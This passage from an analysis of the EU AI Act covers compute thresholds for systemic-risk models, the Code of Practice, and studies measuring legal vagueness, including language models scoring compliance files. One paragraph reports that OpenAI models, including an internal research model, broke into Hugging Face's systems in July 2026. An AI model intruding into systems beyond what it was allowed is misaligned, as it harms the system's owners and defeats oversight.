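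Because the definition is relative, a model can also drop out of the class when competitors improve, even though it is just as useful to a criminal as before. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that the class may change, partly because society may adapt to more advanced models. Such adaptation is plausible for hacking, since software makers can fix the flaws that an older model finds, but much less plausible for help with biological weapons.

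### Two models on either side of the line

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for estimating the training compute of many language models:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is the compute in FLOP, *P* the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 reflects roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Two invented models show how the threshold works:

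| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Training tokens | 16 trillion | 17 trillion |
| Compute | 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10¹³ = 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Presumed to have high-impact capabilities | No | Yes |

Users would probably not notice any difference between A and B, but B's provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before they start. B's provider will therefore usually have to notify the Commission before the model exists.

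### Rebuttal and designation

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the provider of a model above the computing threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by arguing in its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses none. The provider bears the burden of proof and, under the European Commission's guidelines, should submit evidence such as test results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. It cannot rely on its safety measures, because the Commission considers that a model with such measures still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The extra duties apply while the Commission is deciding and end only if it accepts the argument.

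The Commission can also designate a model like A, which is below the threshold, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists the criteria, including the model's size, training data, autonomy and number of users. One criterion is fairly precise because the Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Carey objects that the annex does not specify how to weigh the criteria or whether all of them matter. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the introductory sentence, under which the Commission is to "take into account" the whole list. That wording suggests the Commission must consider every criterion but can decide how much weight to give each.

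A provider whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. A provider that notified its model because it met the threshold can present its arguments "with its notification", but Article 52 has no procedure for it to request a reassessment later, even if competitors have overtaken its model.

The computing threshold mainly determines who has to contact the Commission. When a provider disputes the result, it and the Commission have to argue about what "most advanced" means.

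### How exact the number is

Providers may estimate their compute by any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. An estimate of 9.6 × 10²⁴ for model A is therefore acceptable even if the true figure is 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. If the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the model could be above or below the threshold. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that range corresponds to 13 to 24 trillion training tokens.

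Whether a model reaches the threshold also depends on which compute counts. The guidelines include all computation that directly adjusts the model, as well as computation used to generate synthetic training data, even if the provider later discards the data. They exclude safety tests, failed experiments and computation used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible. Suppose a provider spends 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on training and 2 × 10²⁴ on generating synthetic texts. If it keeps the texts private, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and it must notify the Commission. If it publishes them, the total falls to 9 × 10²⁴ and it need not, even though the model is the same. The Commission's reason is that providers may be unable to distinguish public synthetic data from other public data. That makes sense for data published by others, but a provider should be able to identify data it generated itself.

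These uncertainties affect only models near the threshold. A company that trains a model with 10²³ or 10²⁶ FLOP can tell without a lawyer whether it is over the threshold. Providers have less certainty about whether a system "appreciably" impairs someone's judgement.

### Whom the threshold catches and misses

The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* defends compute as a proxy for risk, because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Providers can also estimate it in advance and have to track it anyway. A submission to the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, supports compute as an imperfect measure for now. It favours giving providers the option of a capability-based test, but concedes that benchmarks are not reliable enough to give legal certainty on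 their own, partly because models soon reach the top scores.

The proxy misses some capable models. The formula assumes that a model uses all its parameters for every token, but many large models use only a fraction of them at a time. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token, trained on 30 trillion tokens, needs

6 × 5 × 10¹⁰ × 3 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

It stays below the threshold, although it has ten times as many parameters as model B. A provider can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train the large model does not count toward the small model's total.

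Carey objects that a model below the threshold could become part of critical infrastructure and endanger it. The resulting system could be high-risk under Annex III regardless of how much compute was used to train the model, which weakens the objection. The threshold's more serious gaps concern models that are dangerous whoever uses them, such as one that is very good at breaking into computers.

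The computing threshold also catches models that pose little additional risk. A provider that trains inefficiently can exceed it with a mediocre model and then has to prove that the model is not very capable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that US bills often combine a high computing threshold with one for training costs or revenue. A revenue threshold would spare a university or a small firm, but would also exempt a dangerous model if its developer earned little.

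### How the number ages

The threshold is fixed, while training methods and budgets change. If the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every year, a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2024 can be matched in 2026 by one trained with 10²⁵, which the presumption does not cover. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that legal definitions based on compute may not be sustainable for this reason. But if the largest training runs reach 10²⁷ FLOP over the same period, a model just above the threshold uses about 1% as much compute as they do and can hardly count as one of the most advanced.

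The threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient if it is meant to track a fixed level of danger, but rise as the leading models advance if "most advanced" is taken literally. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". It mentions algorithmic improvements and better hardware as reasons, but does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall.

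Companies also use more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The formula fits this method poorly, because the model generates much of its own training material. Under the guidelines, the attempts presumably count as artificial data, including the discarded ones, but training a separate model to score them does not. Model A would need only another 4 × 10²³ FLOP of such training to reach the threshold. This could happen after its release, because the Commission treats later training by the same provider as part of the same model. A provider could object that Recital 111 refers to improving a model "prior to deployment".

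Compute used while people use a model does not count toward the threshold. A provider can let a model reason for a minute instead of a second and get better answers without adding to its training total. The Institute for Law & AI lists this among the reasons why compute thresholds come to include models they shouldn't, miss models they should cover, or possibly both, and concludes that legislators must provide for updates.

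The threshold has not changed so far. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that, according to an internal note, the Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵, and there is no sign of a delegated act since.

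The number of models above the threshold is growing. Carey put it at about 25 in 2025, and Bertuzzi reported that tens more would probably cross the threshold within months. Each new provider can try to rebut the presumption, and its arguments have to be assessed individually, so keeping an outdated threshold also adds to the Commission's work.

### Two more numbers in the guidelines

A provider first has to know whether its model is general-purpose. The Act requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but sets no test for either. Under the test suggested in the guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission's draft had proposed 10²². The Commission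 raised the threshold after deciding that some of the small models behind the draft figure were academic research projects and not typical of the market.

The guidelines treat training compute above 10²³ FLOP as a rebuttable indication that a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech, for example, is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold also fits imperfectly with Recital 98, which refers to models with at least a billion parameters. Among the Commission's own examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, and one with 600 million exceeds it at 1.3 × 10²³. But the threshold is easy to use, and without it companies would have had to argue about "significant generality". A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* called the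 criterion fairly straightforward and expected companies to find it fairly easy to check whether it covers their models.

The second number applies to companies that modify someone else's model. They probably become providers if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If they cannot find out or estimate that figure, they use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A bank that trains model B further on its own documents would have to use about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the threshold, which very few banks would consider. Even then, its duties would cover only the modification, unless the model carries systemic risk.

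| Threshold | Source | Consequence | What can override it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 10²³ FLOP, and language, image or video output | Guidelines | Probably a general-purpose model | The range of tasks it can really perform |
| More than a third of the original compute | Guidelines | Modifier probably becomes a provider | Whether the change is significant |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Article 51 | Presumed high-impact capabilities | Rebuttal by the provider |

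The one-third rule is a poor measure of danger. The Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, but someone can remove a model's refusal to help with weapons using a tiny fraction of its original compute. The guidelines allow for such cases by calling the number "indicative". The European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, presents it almost as a fixed rule, stating that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically" when they exceed one third of the original compute. Both documents still use the 2025 figures.

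These numbers don't determine whether an unreleased model counts as being on the market. That question became important in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Andrš (*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, 2026) reports that an internal research model played the broadest confirmed role, and argues that the Act may apply to such models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. But the Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes "essential" to a product or service for others. It is unclear whether "essential" covers a laboratory's use of an unreleased model to write most of the code for its public chatbot.

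### The Code of Practice

The Act words the duties for providers of models with systemic risk briefly and leaves them open to interpretation. These providers must "assess and mitigate" the risks, ensure "adequate" cybersecurity and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out commitments and more detailed measures for meeting these duties. Signing is voluntary. For signatories, the Commission concentrates on whether they keep their commitments, and it may take this into account when it sets a fine. Providers that do not sign have to explain why their own methods are adequate and can expect more requests for information.

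The Code is quite precise about reporting. CSIS notes that its deadlines depend on how serious an incident is, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for several other kinds of serious harm. A provider can work out from these deadlines the date a report is due, which it could not do from the phrase "undue delay".

The Code is much less precise about how much risk is acceptable. Each provider sets and justifies its own criteria, normally by defining measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Suppose two companies' models can both guide a beginner through a known cyberattack. The first company treats this as unacceptable without further safeguards. The second sets its limit at models that discover and exploit new flaws unaided, so it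 releases its model. Both can claim to follow the Code. The AI Office can object that the second company's limit is too high, but the Code contains no number to support the objection.

While negotiators were still drafting the Code, Carey objected that this lets the companies that create the risks define them. Companies may prefer risks that engineers can measure, and a draft had moved threats to fundamental rights to a list of risks for "potential consideration". The defence is again that industry has the expertise, and a regulator with little experience would have had to guess at a limit. Outsiders can also check written criteria, as they can with medical devices.

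### A report on how to read the Code

In October 2026 the Commission published a study of a single commitment in the Code, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Its research question is "How should Commitment 8 be interpreted?" This commitment concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, and has three measures:

- Measure 8.1 requires providers to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance.
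- Measure 8.2 requires "appropriate" resources for the people who have them.
- Measure 8.3 requires providers to promote a "healthy risk culture".

The study concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it finds the greatest need for clarification there. Even with four roles listed, a company still has to decide where one ends and the next begins. The study interprets the measure as lawyers interpret legislation, by looking at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose. It also considers proportionality, and these methods can conflict. For example, the purpose of risk assurance might favour separate people for each role, since checking one's own work provides little assurance, while proportionality might allow a small provider to combine some roles.

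The study ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. A compliance officer who starts with the Act's duty to "mitigate" systemic risks may read the article, the guidelines, the Code and the study before finding instructions specific enough to follow. The checklist may well be worth the trouble, and it appeared only fifteen months after the Code. But it covers part of one commitment, on a matter where industries such as banking have long experience. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is harder, and there is far less experience to draw on.

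### Institutionalised uncertainty or learning by doing

Carey argues that this regime "institutionalises" uncertainty, making it a permanent part of the law rather than reducing it. The threshold is based on past models, and any revision will follow changes that have already happened, but the real decision about which risks to prevent always lies in the future. Carey calls the number an empty formula, a phrase borrowed from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Khutsishvili (2025) makes almost the opposite complaint in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, arguing that the Act treats "general-purpose AI" and "systemic risk" as settled categories although researchers still dispute them. Khutsishvili argues that the Act should treat them as provisional and revise them regularly.

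The concept of systemic risk is as open as Carey describes, and the threshold has been as slow to change as Khutsishvili feared. But Carey's phrase "empty formula" is too harsh a description of the threshold. Although it does not explain what systemic risk is, it requires companies to notify the Commission, often before training begins, and most small developers can tell from it that they don't have to. Without it, every provider would have to decide for itself whether its model was among the most advanced.

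Carey also cites an EU fisheries rule that set the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned the rule because catching mainly large fish removes the ones most likely to produce large offspring. Carey uses the case to show how law can entrench uncertain science. The case can equally support learning by doing, since a rule with a definite mesh size is easier to test and correct than a duty to fish "appropriately".

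The AI Act gives the Commission most of what it needs to learn from experience. Notifications provide it with compute figures and test results from many companies, and since August 2026 it can also evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can revise the guidelines at any time and the threshold by delegated act. Providers can learn less from the Commission's decisions. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and must give a provider reasons when it accepts or rejects a rebuttal, but Article 52 does not require it to publish those reasons. A company with a model slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore see that a similar model is missing from the list without learning which argument persuaded the Commission.

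## Measuring vagueness in the text and in readers' agreement

The share of products that a survey classes as unclear depends on the law, but also on thin product descriptions and cautious assessors. To study vagueness without classifying products, researchers can mark the unclear terms in a legal text, or give several readers the same facts and see whether they reach the same legal result. Language models can do both jobs far more cheaply than lawyers, but this helps only if their readings match lawyers' readings.

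### Agreement beyond chance

Two people can agree by luck, so researchers correct for chance. Suppose assessors A and B each sort the same 100 AI systems:

| | B: high-risk | B: not high-risk | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: high-risk | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| A: not high-risk | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

They agree on 70 systems, so their raw agreement is 0.70. But each calls 45% of the systems high-risk. If both had handed out their labels at random in these proportions, they would have agreed on "high-risk" in 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% of cases and on "not high-risk" in 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.505. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

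kappa = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

Kappa is 1 if the assessors always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two assessors, and Krippendorff's alpha also works for scores on a scale. Calculated the same way, agreement among the three assessors of German AI products is about 0.47, since they chose the same class for 60.5% of systems and chance would have given about 26%. That figure excludes the systems on which they never agreed.

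Kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose A and B classify 100 systems. If both say "not high-risk" for 90, both say "high-risk" for two, and they disagree on the other eight, four in each direction, their raw agreement is 0.92 but kappa is only 0.29. Alpha can mislead in the same way. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that reads a system's documentation and works out the system's duties under the Act. Five AI ethics experts checked 15 facts that the tool had extracted, and 62 of their 72 answers were "right". Alpha was −0.03, because the other ten answers were spread across the facts about as they would be by chance. A low kappa or alpha is therefore hard to interpret without the raw agreement.

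### Marking open terms

Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of open-texture in law*, wanted to know how much of a law a computer could apply automatically. They use "open texture" for every kind of unclear wording, including ambiguity, vagueness and contested values. Of their 26 participants, 20 were law students who worked in ten pairs. Each pair read about 5,000 words from four texts: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its directive on police data, the Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. The students marked a term as open if they answered yes to any of four questions:

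- Can it stand for more than one quantity, like "periodically"?
- Does it have a broad range of meanings, like "appropriate"?
- Do people disagree about its definition, as with "terrorism"?
- Does it express a value, like "liberty"?

They also scored each term's openness from 1 (low) to 5 (high), or marked it "uncertain".

Working alone, the partners agreed poorly, with an average kappa of 0.24. Each student then saw the words that only the partner had marked and decided which to add. The average kappa rose to 0.70, the figure given in the study's abstract. But this procedure could hardly have lowered agreement, since students were told to add words and not to remove any.

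To check for careless approval, the researchers compared the reasons students gave in the two rounds and found almost the same mix. That makes random answers unlikely, but it does not rule out deference. A student who sees "timely" on a partner's list may well find it open to interpretation without having noticed it before. The agreement score of 0.24 is the better estimate for independent readers, while 0.70 suggests how far they can agree after comparing lists.

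The openness scores are weaker evidence than Guitton and colleagues suggest. When both partners had marked a word, their scores differed by an average of 1.1 points in the first round and 1.26 in the second. The researchers consider these differences small, but two people picking numbers from 1 to 5 at random would differ by 1.6 on average.

On the students' final list, 65.9% of the clauses in the four texts contained an open term. A separate list by two students and two of the researchers gave 59.9%, and the two lists mostly flagged the same clauses (kappa 0.75), so four people may be enough to flag clauses. However, the percentage depends heavily on how researchers combine the readers' lists. In the GDPR, 48% of clauses were open if only words that both partners had found independently counted, and 74.8% if it was enough for one student to suspect a word was open, so the same data could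 support calling the GDPR mostly clear or mostly vague.

Counting words also ignores how much depends on each one. The students' list includes both "month", which can have 28 to 31 days, and "fundamental rights". In Article 6(3) of the AI Act, "significant" helps determine whether a provider must meet nearly all the high-risk duties, but a simple count gives it the same weight as "significant" in a minor procedural clause. Researchers could weight each term by the duties and fines that depend on it, but they would have to justify the weights.

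A count can also miss words that seem clear until someone disputes them. Guitton and colleagues mention a Swiss driver who unbuckled his seat belt at a red light and buckled it again. The Federal Supreme Court had to decide whether he had done this "while driving", and held that he had. Few readers would have marked those words as vague in advance. The researchers theorize that a term becomes more open to interpretation when someone with enough money and a good case challenges it, but their experiment tested only the wording.

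*Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs* (Guitton et al., 2025) used two language models, gpt-3.5-turbo and llama-2-70b-chat, to mark open terms in the GDPR, and 12 annotators judged the output. The models were compared by F1 score, which combines the share of marked terms that are really open with the share of open terms that the model found. Gpt-3.5-turbo scored 0.84, the score a model would get if it marked 100 terms, 80 of them correctly, and missed ten other open terms. Llama-2-70b-chat scored 0.67. But the annotators again agreed poorly with each other about which terms were open, so there was no firm set of correct answers to score the models against.

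Neither study measured the AI Act. "Appropriate" and "significant" appear in both the GDPR and the Act, but the percentages do not apply to the Act. The two models are also far weaker than those available in late 2026.

In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) counted unclear wording in explanations of the Act. They entered six invented scenarios into eight online questionnaires and collected the 48 resulting reports. On average, 65% of a report's sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely", compared with 13% to 23% in collections of mostly scientific text. They warn that scientific prose is not an equivalent baseline and that some hedging is appropriate. The share ranged from 34% to 92% across the tools, although all covered the same six scenarios and the same law, so much of the hedging must come from the tools'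 writers.

### Degrees of truth

Lawniczak and Benzmüller analyse the Act's own wording and propose fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth, for phrases such as "strictly necessary". Another of their examples is "to the extent to which", from the article on changing the list of high-risk uses. They don't count such phrases, so their analysis does not show how common they are.

The manipulation ban illustrates what fuzzy logic can and cannot do. Suppose it is true to degree 0.6 that a companion app "materially" distorts behaviour, 0.7 that it "appreciably" impairs judgement and 0.5 that the harm is "significant". The ban requires all three. Three common versions of fuzzy logic combine the degrees differently:

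| Version | Calculation | Degree to which all three hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gödel | The lowest of the three | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.5 − 2, but at least 0 | 0 |

Someone has to supply the three degrees, choose the version and decide what degree is enough for a fine. A court must ultimately rule on whether the company broke the law. If a program treated 0.5 as the limit, its programmers would have written a precise rule that the legislators never adopted.

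Lawniczak and Benzmüller have not yet applied fuzzy logic to the Act. Their experiments covered duties, bans and permissions, including duties that arise only after someone has broken another duty. The software correctly checked conclusions about parts of Article 5. Once a person has decided that a use is "strictly necessary", the software can work out what follows from that decision.

A formal version of the rules can also be precise but wrong. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) expresses the high-risk rules as a formula under which a system may enter the market if and only if it belongs to a high-risk category and meets every obligation. Read literally, the formula bars all systems outside the high-risk categories, such as spam filters, from the market. Because it contains no vague words, a method that checks only for vagueness would not detect this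 error.

### Applying the Act to the same facts

Agreeing that a word is vague is different from agreeing on how to apply it. Two lawyers can mark "significant" as vague and still have no doubt that a program ranking job applicants is high-risk. They can also consider "safety component" clear but disagree about whether it covers a camera beside a railway track.

Schnitzer and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69 for four specialists who sorted the 87 requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act by content. The raters agreed most on duties to produce documents and least on requirements where they had to recognise risks specific to AI. They classified the kind of duty in each sentence but did not judge whether any product fulfils it, so the kappa does not measure agreement on how to apply the Act.

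Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, come closer to an authority's work. They needed compliance files, but companies publish hardly any, so they had a language model, gpt-4.1-mini, write them in three steps:

1. The model described invented high-risk systems for eight uses, such as hiring, exam supervision and credit scoring.
2. For each use and each of five articles (9, 10, 12, 14 and 15), it planned three versions of the file. The researchers steered one third of the files towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.
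3. It wrote an excerpt of technical documentation for each plan, which makes 8 × 5 × 3 = 120 files.

Six legal experts, including students, graduates and qualified lawyers, then read the files. Three of them scored each file from 1 (very unlikely to comply with the article) to 5 (very likely). They also rated how realistic the files were, and the median rating was 4 out of 5.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, which the researchers call moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Two of the six experts caused much of the disagreement, because one was consistently strict and the other consistently lenient. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. But real authorities will also have strict and lenient officials, so excluding these two would make the Act look more predictable than it is.

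The experts disagreed most about Article 10, on data, and Article 15, on accuracy, which contain the phrases "to the best extent possible" and "appropriate level". The most extreme single case was risk management for credit scoring, which they scored 1, 5 and 5. A provider in that position could be judged almost certainly compliant or almost certainly in breach, depending on the assessor.

Of the 360 scores, 65 (18%) were a 3. This middle score is harder to interpret because it may mean that the article is vague, the file leaves out a fact or the expert could not decide. The experts had also attended the same training session on the Act, run by one of the researchers. Training removes simple mistakes, but it can also pass on one person's interpretation, so the experts may agree from shared habit even if they don't find the text clear. Lawyers in the same firm or ministry may agree for the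 same reason.

The five ethics experts who tested the documentation tool had to classify two real systems under the amended Act. All five rated a program that ranks CVs as high-risk. The other program outlines structures in medical scans and predicts body statistics from them. Three experts rated it as high-risk, one as prohibited, and one could not tell. This shows that people with the same documentation can disagree about whether a product is legal. It does not show how common such splits are, because Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues chose this program knowing that the fact that decides its class is contestable.

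### Language models as readers

Marino and colleagues gave the same 120 files to ten language models and compared their scores with the median of the three experts. They used a weighted kappa, in which a one-point difference counts only a sixteenth as much as a four-point difference. Four of the ten models show the range:

| Model | Weighted kappa | Scored higher than the median expert | Scored lower |
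| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 10.0% of files | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the experts' median for all but seven files. This doesn't show that it agrees with lawyers better than they agree with each other, because the median removes outliers, such as the 1 in the credit-scoring case, while alpha includes them when it compares individual experts.

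Two further trials with GPT-4o suggest that its scores did not depend only on the law. When the researchers told it to be "harsh but fair", its average score moved much closer to the experts', but its overall agreement with them fell. Without the text of the articles, its kappa was still 0.654, higher than o3 mini's with the text. GPT-4o may have learned the Act in training, or it may have scored each file on how diligent the work behind it seemed. In the second case, its scores reveal little about the Act's wording.

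Much newer models have done well on a related task. In the study of the documentation tool, a Claude model agreed with the experts' majority on whether the tool's output was correct and complete for all 37 duties in the sample. But the majority had approved the output for nearly all of these duties, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them almost as often. The same problem arose with A and B, who agreed on 92 systems but still had a low kappa.

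High scores can also result from easy cases. Davvetas and colleagues fixed risk classes with flowcharts, then had a language model write 339 scenarios to fit them. An AI system identified the prohibited scenarios with an F1 score of 0.87 and the high-risk ones with 0.85, but scenarios written to fit a class will mostly be clear members of it. No independent lawyers set the classes, and the researchers' decision to base the limited-risk class partly on Article 10 is doubtful, because that article applies to high-risk systems.

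When models disagree, the cause may be the model rather than the law. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) put 500 difficult legal questions to three models 20 times each, in identical words and with settings meant to remove randomness. The same model sometimes named one party as the winner and sometimes the other. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models' judgements about the ordinary meaning of legal words changed with the form of the question and matched human judgements moderately at best. A chatbot that Tao and colleagues tested on the AI Act classified the same system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. These models are old by now, but newer ones need the same check before anyone uses their uncertainty to measure vagueness.

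Stable answers from a language model can also mislead. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how the US judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the meaning of "landscaping", which can mean making land more attractive or merely maintaining it. If a model gave the same meaning every time, the word would seem clear even though it has two readings.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid some of these problems by having many simulated readers apply a rule to concrete cases. For comparison, 30 people applied each of 20 university speech policies to 20 real controversies. The simulated readers' disagreement correlated with the humans' at 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy was worked much worse, and a score based on how concrete the words were had almost no relation to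 human disagreement. That last result is a reason to be cautious about using word counts to measure vagueness, though it comes from only 20 policies on one subject.

The study also tested the argument that unclear wording helps opponents agree. In four public consultations, more ambiguous statements did not win broader support across opposing groups. Legislators bargaining over a text may behave differently from citizens voting on short statements, so the result only slightly weakens the argument as applied to the AI Act.

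### A better test

The measure that Dong and colleagues propose would suit the Act well, provided that lawyers answered. Each reader gets two questions about a case, such as "Is this system high-risk?" and "Is it outside the high-risk class?" A clear yes counts as 1, a clear no as 0, and someone who cannot affirm either counts as 0.5. If *x* is the average over all readers, then

disagreement = 4 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

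If nine of ten lawyers say yes and one says no, the score is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. If five say yes and five say no, it is 1. It is also 1 if all ten are undecided, but the formula can separate indecision from disagreement. With four yeses, four noes and two undecided lawyers, 0.2 of the score comes from indecision and 0.8 from disagreement. Undecided lawyers will probably tell their clients to be careful, while confident lawyers who disagree will give similar companies opposite advice.

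A good test would need real, fully documented systems, both easy and borderline. The lawyers should come from several member states, work for different employers and classify the systems alone, without shared training. Since the Act is equally authentic in 24 languages, some lawyers should read it in English and others in their own language, so that researchers can distinguish disagreement caused by vague terms from disagreement caused by translation.

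Testing readers before and after they receive guidance would show whether it helps them agree. In their study of practitioners, Schnitzer and colleagues considered the Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system clearer than the Act but thought some uncertainties remained. That is a judgement about the text, and measuring the guidelines' effect on agreement would require two groups of readers. Suppose 60 lawyers each classify 20 systems, half then receive the guidance, and all 60 classify 20 comparable systems. If kappa rises from 0.40 to 0.60 in the group with guidance and from 0.40 to 0.45 in the other, practice explains about 0.05 of the improvement and the guidance about 0.15. At half an hour per system and €200 an hour, the lawyers would cost €240,000. Researchers could also have language models classify the same systems, then use the models for larger samples where their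 answers had matched the lawyers'.

Higher agreement would not prove that the guidance is right. If the Commission says clearly that employers may use emotion recognition for staff training, most lawyers will probably follow it, and agreement will rise. The Court of Justice could still reject that exception because it does not appear in the Act.

The new definition of a safety component would be a good one for researchers to test on lawyers first, because once the Commission publishes its final guidelines, it will be much harder to find lawyers who have not seen any guidance on it.

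## Ways of making the Act more concrete compared

Tests of readers' agreement can reveal which terms cause trouble, but someone with the power to change or explain those terms then has to act. The EU has seven instruments for this:

| Instrument | Does it bind? | How fast can it change? | Who controls it? | Can those affected challenge it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redrafted article | Yes | Eight months for the 2026 amendment, over three years for the Act itself | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Mostly through a national court |
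| Delegated act | Yes | Some months, including three for objections | Commission, with a veto for Parliament and Council | Directly, if it affects them without further measures |
| Commission guidelines | Not the courts | At any time | Commission | Only in a dispute about something else |
| Harmonised standard | No, but it creates a presumption of compliance | Three and a half years for the first one | Standards bodies, with a final check by the Commission | By commenting on the draft, or later in court |
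| Code of practice | No, signing is voluntary | About ten months for the first one | Independent drafters and the AI Office | They can refuse to sign |
| Regulatory sandbox | It protects participants from fines | Case by case | A national authority or the AI Office | Outsiders cannot |
| Court ruling | Yes | Usually more than a year per case | Judges | Not once the Court of Justice has ruled |

Companies can rarely challenge an EU law directly. They normally have to persuade a national court to refer the matter to the Court of Justice, as Rosneft did. Guidelines are even harder to challenge because they are not formally binding. In *FBF* (2021), which concerned guidelines from the European Banking Authority, the Court held that such guidelines cannot be challenged directly, but that national courts can ask it whether they are valid.

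### Delegated acts, guidelines and sandboxes

A delegated act needs no new legislative procedure. Under Article 97, as amended, it takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the deadline. Either can also at any time revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts, but acts already in force remain valid.

The Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses, the four conditions of the Article 6(3) exemption and the computing threshold for general-purpose models. But it cannot amend the definition of an AI system, the manipulation ban, or words such as "acceptable" and "appropriate" in Articles 9 to 15.

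The conditions for using the power can also be vague. To add a use to Annex III, the Commission must find it at least as risky as the uses already listed. The 2021 proposal contained the same comparison, and Hauer and colleagues criticised it because it sets a minimum level of risk that readers have to work out from the examples. It also prevents the Commission from adding a use that deserves regulation but is less risky than those listed.

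Guidelines can explain terms that delegated acts cannot change. They also carry some weight with authorities, since Article 99 requires member states to take them into account when enforcing the Act. But nobody can rely on them for long. In PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Regulate fast, figure out the details later* (2025), the law professor Gloria González Fuster criticises the Commission for publishing its guidelines on the bans only after the bans applied, and for stressing that it can amend or withdraw them at any time. Guidelines can also become outdated before they are finished, as the draft on high-risk systems did when the 2026 amendment replaced a definition it quotes.

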